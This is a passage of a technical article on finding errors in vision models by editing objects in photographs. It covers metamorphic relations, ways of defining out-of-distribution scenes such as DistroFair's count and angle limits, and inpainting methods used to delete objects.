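# Out-of-distribution testing of vision models by deleting, inserting and rotating objects in images

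## What the test does and the terms it needs

Out-of-distribution testing by object editing finds errors in software that interprets images. A tester deletes, inserts or rotates objects in a real photograph until the scene is unlike anything in a chosen collection of photographs, then compares the software's answers before and after the edit. The method comes from software engineering. Testers have applied it to commercial image-recognition services, to perception software for self-driving cars and, more recently, to general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures.

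Suppose a photograph of a street shows three cars, one person and one traffic light, and a model lists them all correctly. The tester first erases the person and fills the gap with pavement. The model should now report three cars and one traffic light. Next, the tester goes back to the original photograph and adds a dog on an empty stretch of pavement. The model should now report the dog as well as everything on the original list. If it reports only two cars, it has made a mistake, because the cars haven't changed. Finally, the tester goes back to the original photograph again and rotates one of the cars, which is seen from behind, by a quarter turn so that it lies on its side. The model should still report the original list, because the rotated object is still a car.

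The *seed image* is the unedited photograph. A *mutation* is a deliberate edit of one or more objects in it, and the result is the *mutated image*. The *model under test* is the vision system whose answers the tester checks. An *exclusion error* occurs when the model stops reporting an unedited object after the mutation. An *inclusion error* occurs when the model starts reporting an extra object that the mutation did not add. Both terms come from *Distribution-aware Fairness Test Generation* by Rajan, Soremekun and colleagues (2023), who found both errors in street scenes. After they pasted two cats into one photograph, Microsoft's image service found two cars instead of the three it had found before. After they erased the people from another, Amazon's service reported two buses when there was only one.

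### What the models are asked to do

The simplest form of image classification gives a whole picture one label, which suits a picture of one object. A street scene needs *multi-label* classification, which lists every class of object present. Object detection also locates each object. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) represents each detection as a box around the object, a label and a confidence score. Even when the test leaves a car unchanged, the detector can stop detecting it, label it a truck or draw its box inaccurately.

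Captioning systems produce a sentence about an image. *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as depicting the *salient*, or most noticeable, objects. This makes omissions harder to judge than in object detection. "Cars waiting at a traffic light" is arguably a fair caption for an image that also shows a person, but a detector that misses the person has failed.

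In visual question answering, a vision-language model (a model that takes an image and a text together) receives a question about a picture and gives a short answer. Whether an edit to the picture changes the right answer depends on the question. The answer to "What colour is the traffic light?" stays the same after all three edits to the street. The answer to "How many people and animals are there?" is one in the seed image, zero after the deletion and two after the insertion. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) therefore warn in *VLTest* that a changed output is not by itself a failure, and that counting changed outputs mixes real errors with correct reactions to a changed input.

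### Rare scenes and the meaning of "out of distribution"

Developers usually judge a vision model by its accuracy on a held-out set, which contains images from the same collection as the training data but not used in training. A held-out set has the same gaps as the collection it came from. If overturned cars appear in one street photograph in 100,000, a held-out set of 5,000 photographs has about a 5% chance of containing one. A model that fails on every overturned car could therefore score as well as a model that never fails on them.

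Taking more photographs is slow. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) cites a RAND Corporation estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their reliability, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. The images also need labels, which took more than 90 minutes of human work per image for one driving benchmark. Some of the most important scenes, such as a car turning suddenly across another's path, are dangerous to stage. Editing existing photographs avoids the delay, the danger and much of the labelling.

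Current models still do much worse on edited images than on ordinary ones. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed one essential part from an object in a real photograph, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked nine vision-language models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models were right 94–100% of the time on the original photographs but 40–70% of the time on the 452 edited ones, where human annotators scored 98%. The benchmark is harsh because a spout is easier to predict from the rest of a kettle than a person is from a street. Error rates for whole deleted objects may well be lower.

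An image is *in-distribution* if it lies inside the range of images in a stated reference set, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it lies outside. Both terms have meaning only relative to that set. For example, an image of a dog on the pavement is out-of-distribution for a collection of street images without dogs, but ordinary for a collection of park photographs. Rajan and colleagues define the range by how many objects of each class appear in an image and at what angles.

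Much of the research on OOD images instead studies classes that the model never learned. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates *semantic shift*, where new classes appear, from *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the classes do not. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) uses a driving example to show why the difference matters. A model trained in sunny weather should still recognise a car in the snow, but if it never learned the class "deer", it should reject a deer rather than assign it to a known class.

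Object-editing tests use unusual arrangements of known objects. The model has learned cars, people and dogs, and only their number, combination or orientation is new, so it should answer, and declining does not count as a success. The tests loosely resemble covariate shift in this respect, but *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reserves that term for cases where the meaning of the image stays constant, and deleting a person from a street scene changes the correct labels as well as the pixels. The cats that Rajan and colleagues inserted are a borderline case. Microsoft's service had found no cats in their sample, so adding one was enough to take an image out of the distribution, yet "cat" is an ordinary label for a commercial image service.

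### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

Every test needs an *oracle*, a rule for deciding whether an answer is wrong. For a photograph, the oracle can be a list of its contents made by a person. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that confidence in a modern AI system may require tests on millions of inputs, and hiring people to label that many is often not feasible. Software engineers call the general difficulty of knowing the right output the *oracle problem*.

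Metamorphic testing was used on conventional software before it was applied to vision models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the technical report that introduced the technique, discusses a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. The path it returns may look sensible, but it is hard to confirm that no shorter one exists. A tester can instead run the program again from the destination back to the start. If every link has the same length in both directions, the two distances must be equal.

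The sine function gives an even simpler case. Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits and a tester wants to know whether its value for 1.234 is right. Nobody has the answer to hand. But for every x,

sin(π − x) = sin(x),

so the tester runs the program on 1.234 and then on π − 1.234. If the two results differ by more than rounding allows, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without ever knowing the sine of 1.234. A *metamorphic relation* is a relation of this sort, one that the inputs and outputs of two or more runs must satisfy together. Terragni writes it as R_i ⇒ R_o: if the inputs stand in relation R_i, the outputs must stand in relation R_o. For the sine, R_i is "the second input is π minus the first" and R_o is "the outputs are equal". For the street, R_i might be "the mutated image is the seed image plus a dog", and R_o "the two lists agree except for the dog".

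A broken relation shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. An intact relation is only weak evidence that the answers are right, since a program that returns zero for every input also passes the sine test. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) raises the same problem for vision-language models that read charts and other figures, where a check that only requires two answers to match will miss a model that makes the same mistake both times.

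Object edits offer a partial way out, because some of the answers ought to change. Let S(c) be the number of objects of class c that the model reports in the seed image, and M(c) the number it reports in the mutated image. For every class other than the edited one, the answer must stay the same:

M(c) = S(c).

For the edited class e, the relation depends on the mutation. Inserting k objects should make M(e) equal to S(e) + k. Deleting every object in the class should make M(e) equal to 0, even if the model had miscounted them beforehand. Rotating an object should leave M(e) equal to S(e), since rotation doesn't change the number of objects.

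Captions need looser rules, because a caption need not mention everything in the image. Yu, Yao and colleagues require that the caption after an insertion name only the original objects and the new one, and that it use singular and plural correctly, so "two cows" is an error when there is only one. For deletions, *ROME* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires that the later caption name no class of object that the earlier one didn't, and that it no longer name a class once the last object of that class has been removed.

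Many tests check only the answers that must stay the same. Wang leaves the inserted object out of the comparison because an unnatural join between a pasted object and its background can itself disrupt a detector. Rajan and colleagues likewise leave out the edited class, because they expect more errors in it than in the others. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that a model is not penalized for still reporting a person who has been erased from the image. Luo and colleagues found a very similar error to be common.

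*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of pictures, and a model fails if it gives the same answers for both. In one pair, the original shows a laboratory with a microscope, and the edited copy has a toaster in the microscope's place. The model must say whether each object is visible in each picture, and it passes only if all four answers are right. Six recent models passed between 0% and 10% of these cases. However, the test includes only questions that another model had already got wrong, so the scores show that hard cases exist but give little indication of how often a model would fail on unselected ones.

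### What "semantic-preserving" demands

A mutation is *semantic-preserving* if it leaves the meaning of everything except the edited object unchanged. In practice, the unedited objects must keep their labels, and the scene must be one that could exist in the world.

An edit can meet one demand and fail the other. Inserting a bus in front of the traffic light produces a possible scene but hides the light, so a model is right to stop reporting it. A car hanging in the air above the road leaves every label correct, but no camera will ever record that scene. Woodlief and colleagues call the second demand *conformity*, meaning that the image could have come from some configuration of the real world. If an image doesn't conform, they argue, a model's failure on it is probably a false alarm that would never occur outside the test.

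Out-of-distribution test scenes should be possible but unlikely. The overturned car meets both conditions, and it would be useless for this test if it were common. Yu, Yang and colleagues instead prefer *natural* images, meaning ones likely to appear in the real world, and they object to test images such as a horse standing on a roof.

A tester also cannot assume that an edit has met the two demands. Rajan and colleagues state that their editing tools do not guarantee it. The same problem can arise with text. Terragni's group checked by hand 937 broken relations from tests of language models and found that only about 62% were real faults. Some of the false alarms came from edits that accidentally changed the meaning.

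Other ways of altering an image avoid part of this problem. A tester can add noise or fog to the whole photograph, and the old labels still apply because neither changes which objects are there. Woodlief and colleagues see it as a weakness that such changes produce no new scenes. The foggy street still has three cars, one person and one traffic light in their usual places. An object edit changes what is in the scene and leaves most of the pixels alone, so when a distant, untouched car disappears from the model's output, the tester knows that the edit caused it. Weather effects also make little sense indoors, as Wang points out. Each approach finds weaknesses that the other would miss.

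### Where the method came from

Metamorphic testing was already two decades old when Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. Depending on the position, a leading object detector missed the elephant or mistook it for a chair, and stopped detecting cups and books elsewhere in the room. In a wider set of images, at 4.5% of the positions where the pasted object did not cover the original objects, the detections of those objects no longer matched those made before pasting, even by a loose standard. The paper notes that the hard edges of a pasted object may themselves be out-of-distribution. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used generated objects instead of cut-outs and found that whether a detector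 overlooked an object depended more on the object's position than on what it was.

In 2019, Wang turned object insertion into a systematic metamorphic test for detectors with a program named MetaOD. The two captioning studies followed in 2022 and 2023. Also in 2023, Rajan and colleagues combined deletion, insertion and rotation in one program, DistroFair. It first learns the number and angles of objects of each class in a set of photographs, then edits the photographs until they fall outside the range it learned. DistroFair tests whether image services make more errors on some classes of object than on others, and about 21% of the images it generated exposed such a difference.

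## Choosing which distribution to leave, and by how much

Before editing an image, a tester has to specify the set of images that the mutated image should fall outside. This set could be the model's training data, a sample of photographs that the tester can inspect, or the scenes that the model will encounter in use. The dog on the pavement may be missing from a sample of street photographs, but the training data of a commercial image service almost certainly contains similar images, and such a scene is uncommon but expected for a self-driving car in a city.

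The training data would be the most informative reference, since they show what the model had a chance to learn, but testers can rarely see them. Lin, Bai and colleagues point out in *OODBench* (2026) that the developers of most mainstream vision-language models keep them closed or release only their parameters. Guessing what the data contain is risky. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web, appeared to cope well with *renditions*, such as drawings and paintings. Researchers took this as a sign that it could generalize beyond photographs, but the supposedly out-of-distribution test had mostly used familiar material. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), renditions made up an estimated 8–14% of a random subset of web data similar to CLIP's, and versions of CLIP trained only on natural images did much worse on renditions than versions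 trained on equally large sets that included them.

The scenes expected in use matter most for safety, but someone has to specify them. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, leaves this judgement to developers because it depends on the application. A surveillance system should recognize an object at any size, but a model that assesses the size of vegetables should not ignore size. Likewise, forty cars in one picture would be extreme for a side street but normal for a car park.

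For DistroFair, Rajan and colleagues sampled 300 photographs containing traffic lights from MS-COCO, a general collection of everyday scenes, and 315 street photographs of Bremen from Cityscapes. They kept to street scenes partly so that the program would not insert a car into a picture of the sky. "Out-of-distribution" in their results therefore means unusual for these few hundred street photographs, not necessarily for the data that Amazon, Google or Microsoft used for training.

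### How DistroFair draws the boundary

DistroFair first counts the objects of each class in every photograph, using Detectron2, a software library that detects objects and marks which pixels belong to each. A photograph of a street with three cars, one person and one traffic light becomes the list (3, 1, 1), with zeros for every other class.

The program then groups photographs with similar lists, using the standard *k-means* algorithm. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Grouping keeps a photograph of a quiet side street from sharing its limits with one of a crowded junction.

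Within each group, or *cluster*, DistroFair records three things for every class: the smallest number of objects in any photograph, the largest number, and the set of angles at which the objects appear. Let n_c(I) be the number of objects of class c in image I, and Θ_c(I) the set of their angles. For a cluster R of reference images,

min_c = the smallest n_c(I) for any I in R,

max_c = the largest n_c(I) for any I in R,

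Θ_c = all the angles that occur in Θ_c(I) for any I in R.

A mutated image I′ is out-of-distribution with respect to R and c if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

n_c(I′) < min_c,

n_c(I′) > max_c,

Θ_c(I′) ⊄ Θ_c.

The last condition means that at least one object of class c is at an angle that no object of that class has in the cluster. One departure from the cluster in one class is enough, even if the rest of the image is ordinary.

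The definition also fixes the size of the edit. To push a seed image I over the upper limit, the program must insert at least

max_c − n_c(I) + 1

objects of class c. Suppose a cluster has five photographs, containing 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 cars. The minimum is 1 and the maximum is 6. A seed image with 2 cars needs 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 more, which makes 7. Deleting one of its cars leaves it in distribution, while deleting both takes it below the minimum.

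Without the photograph with 6 cars, the maximum falls to 3, and the same seed image needs only 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 more cars to exceed it.

### Problems with the definition

One crowded photograph has changed the test from adding two cars to adding five. It may even have prevented the test, because DistroFair skips an image when it cannot find room for enough objects. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because adding photographs can raise the maximum but never lower it. A sample ten times the size would probably put the boundary even further out. With a few hundred photographs in a cluster, a tester could ignore the most crowded 5%, but would then label some real photographs out-of-distribution.

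Clustering helps only partly. K-means might put the crowded photograph in its own cluster, but the minimum and maximum there would both be 6, so adding or deleting one car would make the image out-of-distribution. In the remaining cluster, a street with 4 cars would now be out-of-distribution even though the sample contains a street with 6. "Out-of-distribution" then means "unusual for photographs like this one", which is weaker than "unlike anything in the sample", and it depends on how many clusters the tester chooses.

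A second problem is that the definition gives each class its own range. If some photographs in a cluster show up to six cars and no people, and others show up to twelve people and no cars, an image with six cars and twelve people would count as in-distribution, although nothing in the cluster resembles it. The definition also does not include position. Rajan and colleagues give a car on the wrong side of the road as an example of the rare scenes they want to test, but under their definition that car is in-distribution unless its angle is new.

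The limits work poorly for two of the three edits, deletion and rotation. A count can't be negative, so no deletion can breach a minimum of zero. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the classes they edited had a minimum of zero, so they had no clear boundary between deletions that left the distribution and those that did not. They also report that any rotation of an object in their data produced an out-of-distribution image. If every car in a cluster is upright, a 3° tilt puts the image out of distribution, just as turning the car upside down does. The boundary separates mild edits from severe ones only for insertion, so their comparison of in-distribution and out-of-distribution mutations covers insertion alone.

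It is also unclear which model's counts set the limits. In the algorithm that Rajan and colleagues present, the ranges come from the objects that the model under test detects, but in their description of the experiments, the distribution comes from Detectron2. The two could give very different limits, because the commercial services missed most of the objects in some streets. In one photograph, Microsoft's service detected 3 of 15 cars, 2 of 7 people and 1 of 5 traffic lights. If 3 were the most cars it detected in any image in the cluster, a mutated image with 4 cars would count as out-of-distribution, even though the photograph contains 15.

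Such errors would tend to give the lowest maximums to the classes that a service misses most often, so DistroFair would insert fewer objects of those classes. This is awkward because the program is meant to compare error rates between classes. Using the model's own reports requires no labels or second detector. However, a separate detector seems the better choice where one is available, because its mistakes are less likely to coincide with those of the model under test.

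### Learning the boundary from the images

A tester can train a *generative model* instead of choosing what to count. The model learns what the reference images look like as a whole and scores new images by how probable they are. Software testers first used this approach to keep tests inside the distribution. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) argued that when a test generator ignores the distribution, nobody can tell whether an error reveals a fault in the model or a gap in its training data. They ran 451 experimental configurations with 42 neural networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Accounting for the distribution, both in testing and in retraining on the errors found, beat retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%.

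Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, turn such a score into a boundary. They trained a *variational autoencoder* on the same data as the model under test. This network compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image. The score is the *reconstruction probability*, which is how likely the network is to reproduce the original image from its code, and it should be high for familiar images. To set the threshold, they scored a second dataset that was certainly out of distribution and chose the value that best separated the two datasets. For handwritten digits, the second dataset was pictures of clothing, and the threshold wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the clothes.

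They applied this boundary to images from three existing test generators and found that, on average, 42% fell outside it. However, the figure depends heavily on the generative model. For one test generator, the autoencoder rejected 36–46% of the images made to test three of the four digit classifiers, and less than 1% of those made to test the fourth. A different generative model, PixelCNN++, rejected every image in all four cases. Both models had separated digits from clothes almost perfectly, so models that agree on easy cases can evidently still disagree on subtle ones.

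A learned density can also rank images in the wrong order. Dola and colleagues note that an autoencoder trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles can give higher scores to pictures of house numbers, which it has never seen. They chose their two datasets partly because this problem doesn't arise with them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why a better density model need not help. Let p(x) be the probability density of an image x under the reference distribution. The density measures how common x is there, but deciding whether x came from somewhere else requires a comparison,

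p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and p(x) alone does not determine this ratio. Their illustration uses single numbers in place of images. In-distribution values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and out-of-distribution values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio is then

p(x | OOD) / p(x) = e^(2x − 2).

The values 3 and −3 are equally rare in the reference distribution, so a perfect density model gives them the same score. But 3 is about 55 times more likely under the other distribution than under the reference, while −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the reference.

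This objection is weaker when the tester makes the foreign images, because their origin is already known. The greater difficulty with street images is that an object can be very small relative to the whole image. In a two-megapixel photograph, a distant dog measuring 40 by 30 pixels occupies 0.06% of the image, and adding it may hardly change a score for the whole image. A clumsy join around the dog could easily change the score more than the dog itself does. The foreign dataset is also harder to choose than it was for digits, because a threshold that separates streets from kitchens would probably accept every edited street. Dola and colleagues tested only images of digits, so their results give little reason to expect that the method can distinguish three cars from seven.

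In principle, a learned distribution could capture the combinations that separate ranges miss. Newer generators use such a distribution without drawing an explicit boundary. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a *diffusion model*, which makes images by gradually removing noise, to produce controlled test images without a specially prepared dataset. Like related methods, it creates new in-distribution images from what the generator has learned. This suits a tester who wants plausible variety, but it is less useful for leaving a distribution by a stated amount, because the limits exist only inside the generator. A tester also cannot assume that a good generator can be used to detect out-of-distribution images. Li and colleagues found that a modern diffusion model could fail badly at this when they used its training loss as the score.

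### Using a recognition model's own signals

A less demanding option is to use a classifier's internal signals, such as the distance between a new image's *features*, the classifier's internal description of it, and the features of the training images. Li and colleagues tried to detect dogs this way with a network trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that had not required it to learn what separates dogs from cats. The distance was larger for a random dog image than for a random image of a familiar class only 54% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

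The other signal is uncertainty about the label, which is a particular problem for scenes with many objects. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gives each photograph one official label, but many show several classes. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much more uncertain about these photographs, even though they came from the same collection as the training data. Uncertainty separated them from out-of-distribution images only slightly better than chance. Nearly every street photograph contains several classes, so a tester who relied on this signal could mistake ordinary streets for out-of-distribution ones.

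*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared detection methods on three new benchmarks. The methods ranked differently than on conventional benchmarks, and none was best across all kinds of shift.

Lin and colleagues draw the boundary around individual objects rather than whole images. They count an object as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the scene or appears in an abnormal form. To find such objects, they use models like CLIP to score how well an image x matches the name c of an object in it. They show that, under ideal training, this score rises and falls with the *pointwise mutual information*,

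PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ],

which is high when the image and the name occur together more often than chance would predict. Objects that several scoring models flagged became the hard part of the benchmark, and objects on which the models disagreed became the simpler part. People then checked the selection. The result was about 40,000 yes-or-no samples, on which ten vision-language models did notably worse than on ordinary material, even though the classes were common.

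This is useful for object editing because a car and a dog in the same street can fall on different sides of the boundary, and a car on its side can count as abnormal without a list of abnormal angles. But the score measures how strongly the image supports the word "car", and one car may already support it fully, so adding a seventh car is unlikely to change the score.

It is also somewhat circular to select objects that one set of models matches poorly and then report that related models do badly on them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) distinguishes between an input that is foreign and one that a model gets wrong. Lin and colleagues do offer independent evidence, since they found negligible overlap in meaning between the objects they selected and the training data of open models. Even so, a tester who wants to know whether unusual scenes cause errors needs to define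 the boundary of the distribution without using model errors.

### Ordering scenes by what occurs together

Counts and densities give a tester no simple way to show that adding a cow to a street is stranger than adding a dog. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022) faced a similar problem with backgrounds in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*. They wanted to cut an object out of one photograph and place it in a series of increasingly unlikely scenes, but scenes such as deserts, gardens and kitchens have no natural order, unlike rotation angles.

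Their solution was to measure how often things occur together. A recognition model lists the contents of each photograph as keywords. For two keywords a and b, the *support* is the share of all photographs that contain both, and the *confidence* is

confidence(a → b) = support(a and b) / support(a),

or the share of photographs with a that also contain b. Suppose 160 of 200 street photographs contain a car, 80 of those also contain a traffic light, and 8 also contain a dog. The confidence from "car" to "traffic light" is 80/160 = 0.5, and from "car" to "dog" it is 8/160 = 0.05.

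The confidences become weights in a network of keywords, so the tester can rank even pairs that never occur together. Suppose no photograph contains both a car and a cow, but 5 of the 20 photographs with a dog also contain a cow. The path from "car" through "dog" to "cow" has a weight of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 if the tester multiplies the confidences along it, one of the options Liao and colleagues suggest. Adding a traffic light to a street with cars is then the smallest departure, adding a dog is a larger one, and adding a cow is the largest.

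Liao and colleagues used the network to widen their search for backgrounds. One photograph yielded only the keywords "sky" and "tree", which the network linked to "earth" with a weight of 52.1%, to "field road" with 50.8% and to "water" with 20.3%. A further step led to cornfields and a florist's shop. For a picture of a fish, going four steps out gave a better mixture of backgrounds than choosing at random or matching the original keywords. They judged that the random backgrounds included too many highly implausible scenes and that the matching ones were too narrow.

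In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, the later conference version, Liao and Chen found that keyword-based selection struck a better balance between the diversity of the test images and the consistency of human judgements based on the results than random or nearest-neighbour selection did. They measured diversity as the share of the model's artificial neurons that the images activated. This measure is somewhat suspect, because Dola and colleagues found that images outside the distribution often activate at least as many neurons as images inside it.

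The same network could rank objects for insertion, and it would catch some of the odd pairings that DistroFair's separate ranges let through. But it records only whether things are present, so it can't distinguish seven cars from one, or a car on its side from an upright one. It also links keywords in pairs, so a strange combination of three objects would pass if each pair were familiar. Liao and colleagues' procedure works poorly for busy streets because they discard any background that already contains the class under test, which rules out adding a fourth car to a street with three.

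Counts and co-occurrence are therefore best used together, as scales rather than as a single threshold. Liao calls a variation *definable* if a tester can describe it, quantify it and control it in steps. The number of inserted cars and the angle of a rotated car meet this definition, and co-occurrence gives a rough scale for which object to insert. Liao's example is a model that performs well when images are rotated by less than 10° and badly beyond that, which an average score would conceal. A tester could also add cars to the street one at a time and note when the traffic light first disappears from the model's output. If that happens at the third added car, the finding holds whether the cluster's maximum was 3 or 6.

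## Deleting objects

To delete an object, a tester finds its *segmentation mask* (the set of pixels that belong to it), widens the mask to include the object's shadow and reflection, fills the masked region with plausible background (*inpainting*), and inspects the result. In the street with three cars, one person and one traffic light, the mask for the person should also cover the shadow on the pavement. Otherwise the shadow remains in the mutated image and is some reason for a model to still report a person.

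Software can now find most masks, but they need checking. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) questioned vision-language models about MS-COCO photographs before and after deleting objects. They made the masks with Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, because the polygon outlines supplied with the photographs often miss part of the object. They point out that a leftover as small as a cat's tail reveals that a cat was there. They also widened each mask by a margin, but this didn't reliably cover the object's shadow, so people sorted the results and repaired the poor ones by hand.

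Deleting an object from driving footage is harder because the same object appears in successive frames and sometimes in several cameras. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tracked each mask automatically from frame to frame, corrected it by hand, and discarded any edit that left evidence of the object, such as the red glare of a deleted vehicle's tail lights.

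### Filling the hole

Both BEAF and ROME, the captioning test from 2023, filled their holes with a network named LaMa. Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues (2021), in *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions*, designed it for large holes. Let x be the image and m a mask that is 1 for every pixel to keep and 0 for every pixel to replace. The network f computes the finished image x̂ in a single pass,

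x̂ = f(x ⊙ m, m),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and so blanks out the hole. The network also needs m itself, because a blanked pixel would otherwise look the same as a black one.

In an ordinary image network, each layer computes a pixel's new value from a small neighbourhood, typically 3 by 3 pixels. In the middle of a wide hole, the whole neighbourhood is missing, and information from the hole's edge takes many layers to get there. LaMa's layers have a second branch that uses a Fourier transform to express the image as a sum of waves, adjusts the waves, and converts them back. Each wave extends across the whole picture, so even the early layers can use information from all of the picture. Waves also suit repeating patterns such as fences and rows of windows.

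Suvorov and colleagues compared this design with a larger network that used only ordinary layers. They scored both by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower is better. The ordinary network was slightly better on narrow holes (0.60 against 0.63) but much worse on wide ones (3.51 against 2.21).

LaMa learns by restoring real photographs in which large random areas are missing. The training compares the features that a recognition network extracts from the restored and original images, and another network is trained to distinguish filled patches from real ones. Scoring the results pixel by pixel would reward blur, because a missing area can be filled in many plausible ways and the average of these has the lowest expected error.

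Inpainting quality still falls as the hole grows, so in ROME Yu and colleagues never deleted the largest object in a photograph. LaMa remains useful because it is fast. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses it, even though newer models produce better-looking results, because its method needs about 1,000 edited images to explain one classifier decision.

Many of those newer models are diffusion models, which turn noise in the hole into a filling that suits the surrounding photograph. Each run produces one particular filling rather than a blurry average. But because the model has learned what photographs usually contain, it may fill a person-shaped gap on a pavement with another person. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *CrimEdit* that naive inpainting models often put random objects in the hole, and that prompts such as "empty" or "background" usually don't prevent this. A leftover shadow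 makes the problem worse. In an example from *Visual Jenga* (Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros, 2025), a strong shadow led Adobe's Firefly editor to insert a new object instead of removing one. If a tester overlooks such a replacement, a vision model that correctly reports the new object will appear to have failed.

Removal models address this by training on pairs of photographs of the same scene, one with the object and one without. Given the first photograph and the mask, the network has to produce the second. The second photograph never contains a substitute object. It doesn't contain the object's shadow either, even where the shadow lay outside the mask, so the network learns to remove shadows too.

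Jeon and colleagues trained one diffusion model on such pairs in both directions, to remove objects and to insert them. At each step of a removal, the model predicts the noise twice, once under the removal instruction (ε_r) and once under the insertion instruction (ε_i), and combines the two:

(1 + w) ε_r − w ε_i = ε_r + w (ε_r − ε_i).

The last term pushes the image away from what an insertion would produce, and w sets how strongly. With w = 1.5, CrimEdit scored 23.2 decibels on 100 difficult photographs with large holes, repeating patterns or complex shadows. The score measures how closely each result matches the real photograph without the object, and higher is better. RORem, another model trained on pairs, scored 22.4, and PowerPaint, which relies on learned prompts, scored 19.5.

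Training on pairs doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Attentive Eraser, which needs no pairs, also scored 22.4, while OmniEraser, which uses them, scored 21.1. Half the test photographs came from the same collection as CrimEdit's training pairs, which probably helped CrimEdit. The extra term barely raised this score, from 23.19 to 23.25.

Human judgement of the actual test images is more useful to a tester than a general benchmark. Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate three removal methods on driving frames, with 5 as the best score. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, RORem 3.65 and DiffuEraser, a method designed for video, 3.40. ObjectClear can also edit shadows, reflections and glare outside the mask. Its lead was largest on the question about those effects, where it scored 4.67, compared with 3.44 for RORem and 3.21 for DiffuEraser.

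### One object, a whole class or a part

Deleting one of the three cars tests whether the model can count, since the right answer falls from three to two. The tester can then delete another car, or the person, and keep every intermediate image. ROME builds its tests this way and compares each image with every later one in the chain. For a photograph with n removable objects, each object is in both images of a pair, only in the fuller one, or in neither. That gives 3ⁿ combinations, of which 2ⁿ are useless because the two images are identical, so the number of pairs is

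3ⁿ − 2ⁿ.

A photograph with eight objects can give 6,305 pairs of images. Yu and colleagues stopped after two deletions per photograph and still obtained 9,250 pairs from 226 seed images. The tests are less varied than these totals suggest, because all the pairs from one photograph share its background.

DistroFair deletes every object of the chosen class, a choice that Rajan and colleagues made for simplicity. BEAF does the same. This makes the expected answer very clear. If an image contains three cars, deleting all of them should change the answer to "Is there a car?" from yes to no, whereas deleting one should leave it at yes. However, deleting every object leaves a larger hole, so if a crowded pavement is emptied, much of the street behind it has to be invented.

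A tester can also delete only part of an object. A bicycle without its handlebar is still a bicycle, so a list of the objects in the scene should not change, and only a question about the handlebar will show whether the model detected the deletion. These tests are hardest for a model that answers based on what a scene usually contains rather than what the image shows.

### Objects that hold up other objects

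Deleting a table from an image can leave the cup that was on it floating in the air. The cup keeps its label, but the scene is no longer possible, so the mutation does not preserve the image's semantics. The tester has to delete the cup before the table, or delete both together, and so needs to know which objects depend on which.

Bhattad and colleagues infer this from how often things appear together. Photographs of cups nearly always show a table, while most photographs of tables show no cup. In symbols,

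P(table | cup) ≫ P(cup | table),

which suggests that the cup depends on the table. To apply the idea to a single photograph, they make use of the same behaviour that spoils deletions. They mask one object and let a diffusion model fill the hole 16 times. When they masked a cat sitting on a table, the model put many different things in its place. When they masked the table, the model kept producing something like a table, since the cat still needed a surface to sit on.

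They turn this into a score,

diversity = 1 − s_CLIP × s_DINO,

where s_CLIP and s_DINO are the average similarities between the fillings and the original object, as measured by two image-recognition models and adjusted for the object's size. Suppose the similarities are 0.5 and 0.4 for the cat, and 0.9 and 0.8 for the table. The cat then scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and the table 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The object with the highest score goes first, so the cat leaves before the table.

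The method chose the right order of deletion for 610 of 668 pairs of objects in indoor photographs, or 91%. This was only slightly better than always deleting the smaller object first, which was right 90% of the time. In a harder test, the task was to empty 56 whole scenes one object at a time. A human judge accepted 71% of the method's sequences and 43% of those that went from smallest to largest.

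The score reflects which objects usually appear together and involves no physics. A number plate supports nothing, but it would probably get a low score because the model would keep painting a number plate in the gap. The method is more useful for kitchens and desks than for street scenes, where the ground supports almost everything and a tester could simply list the exceptions, such as a bicycle with a rider.

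### Missing parts and the models of 2026

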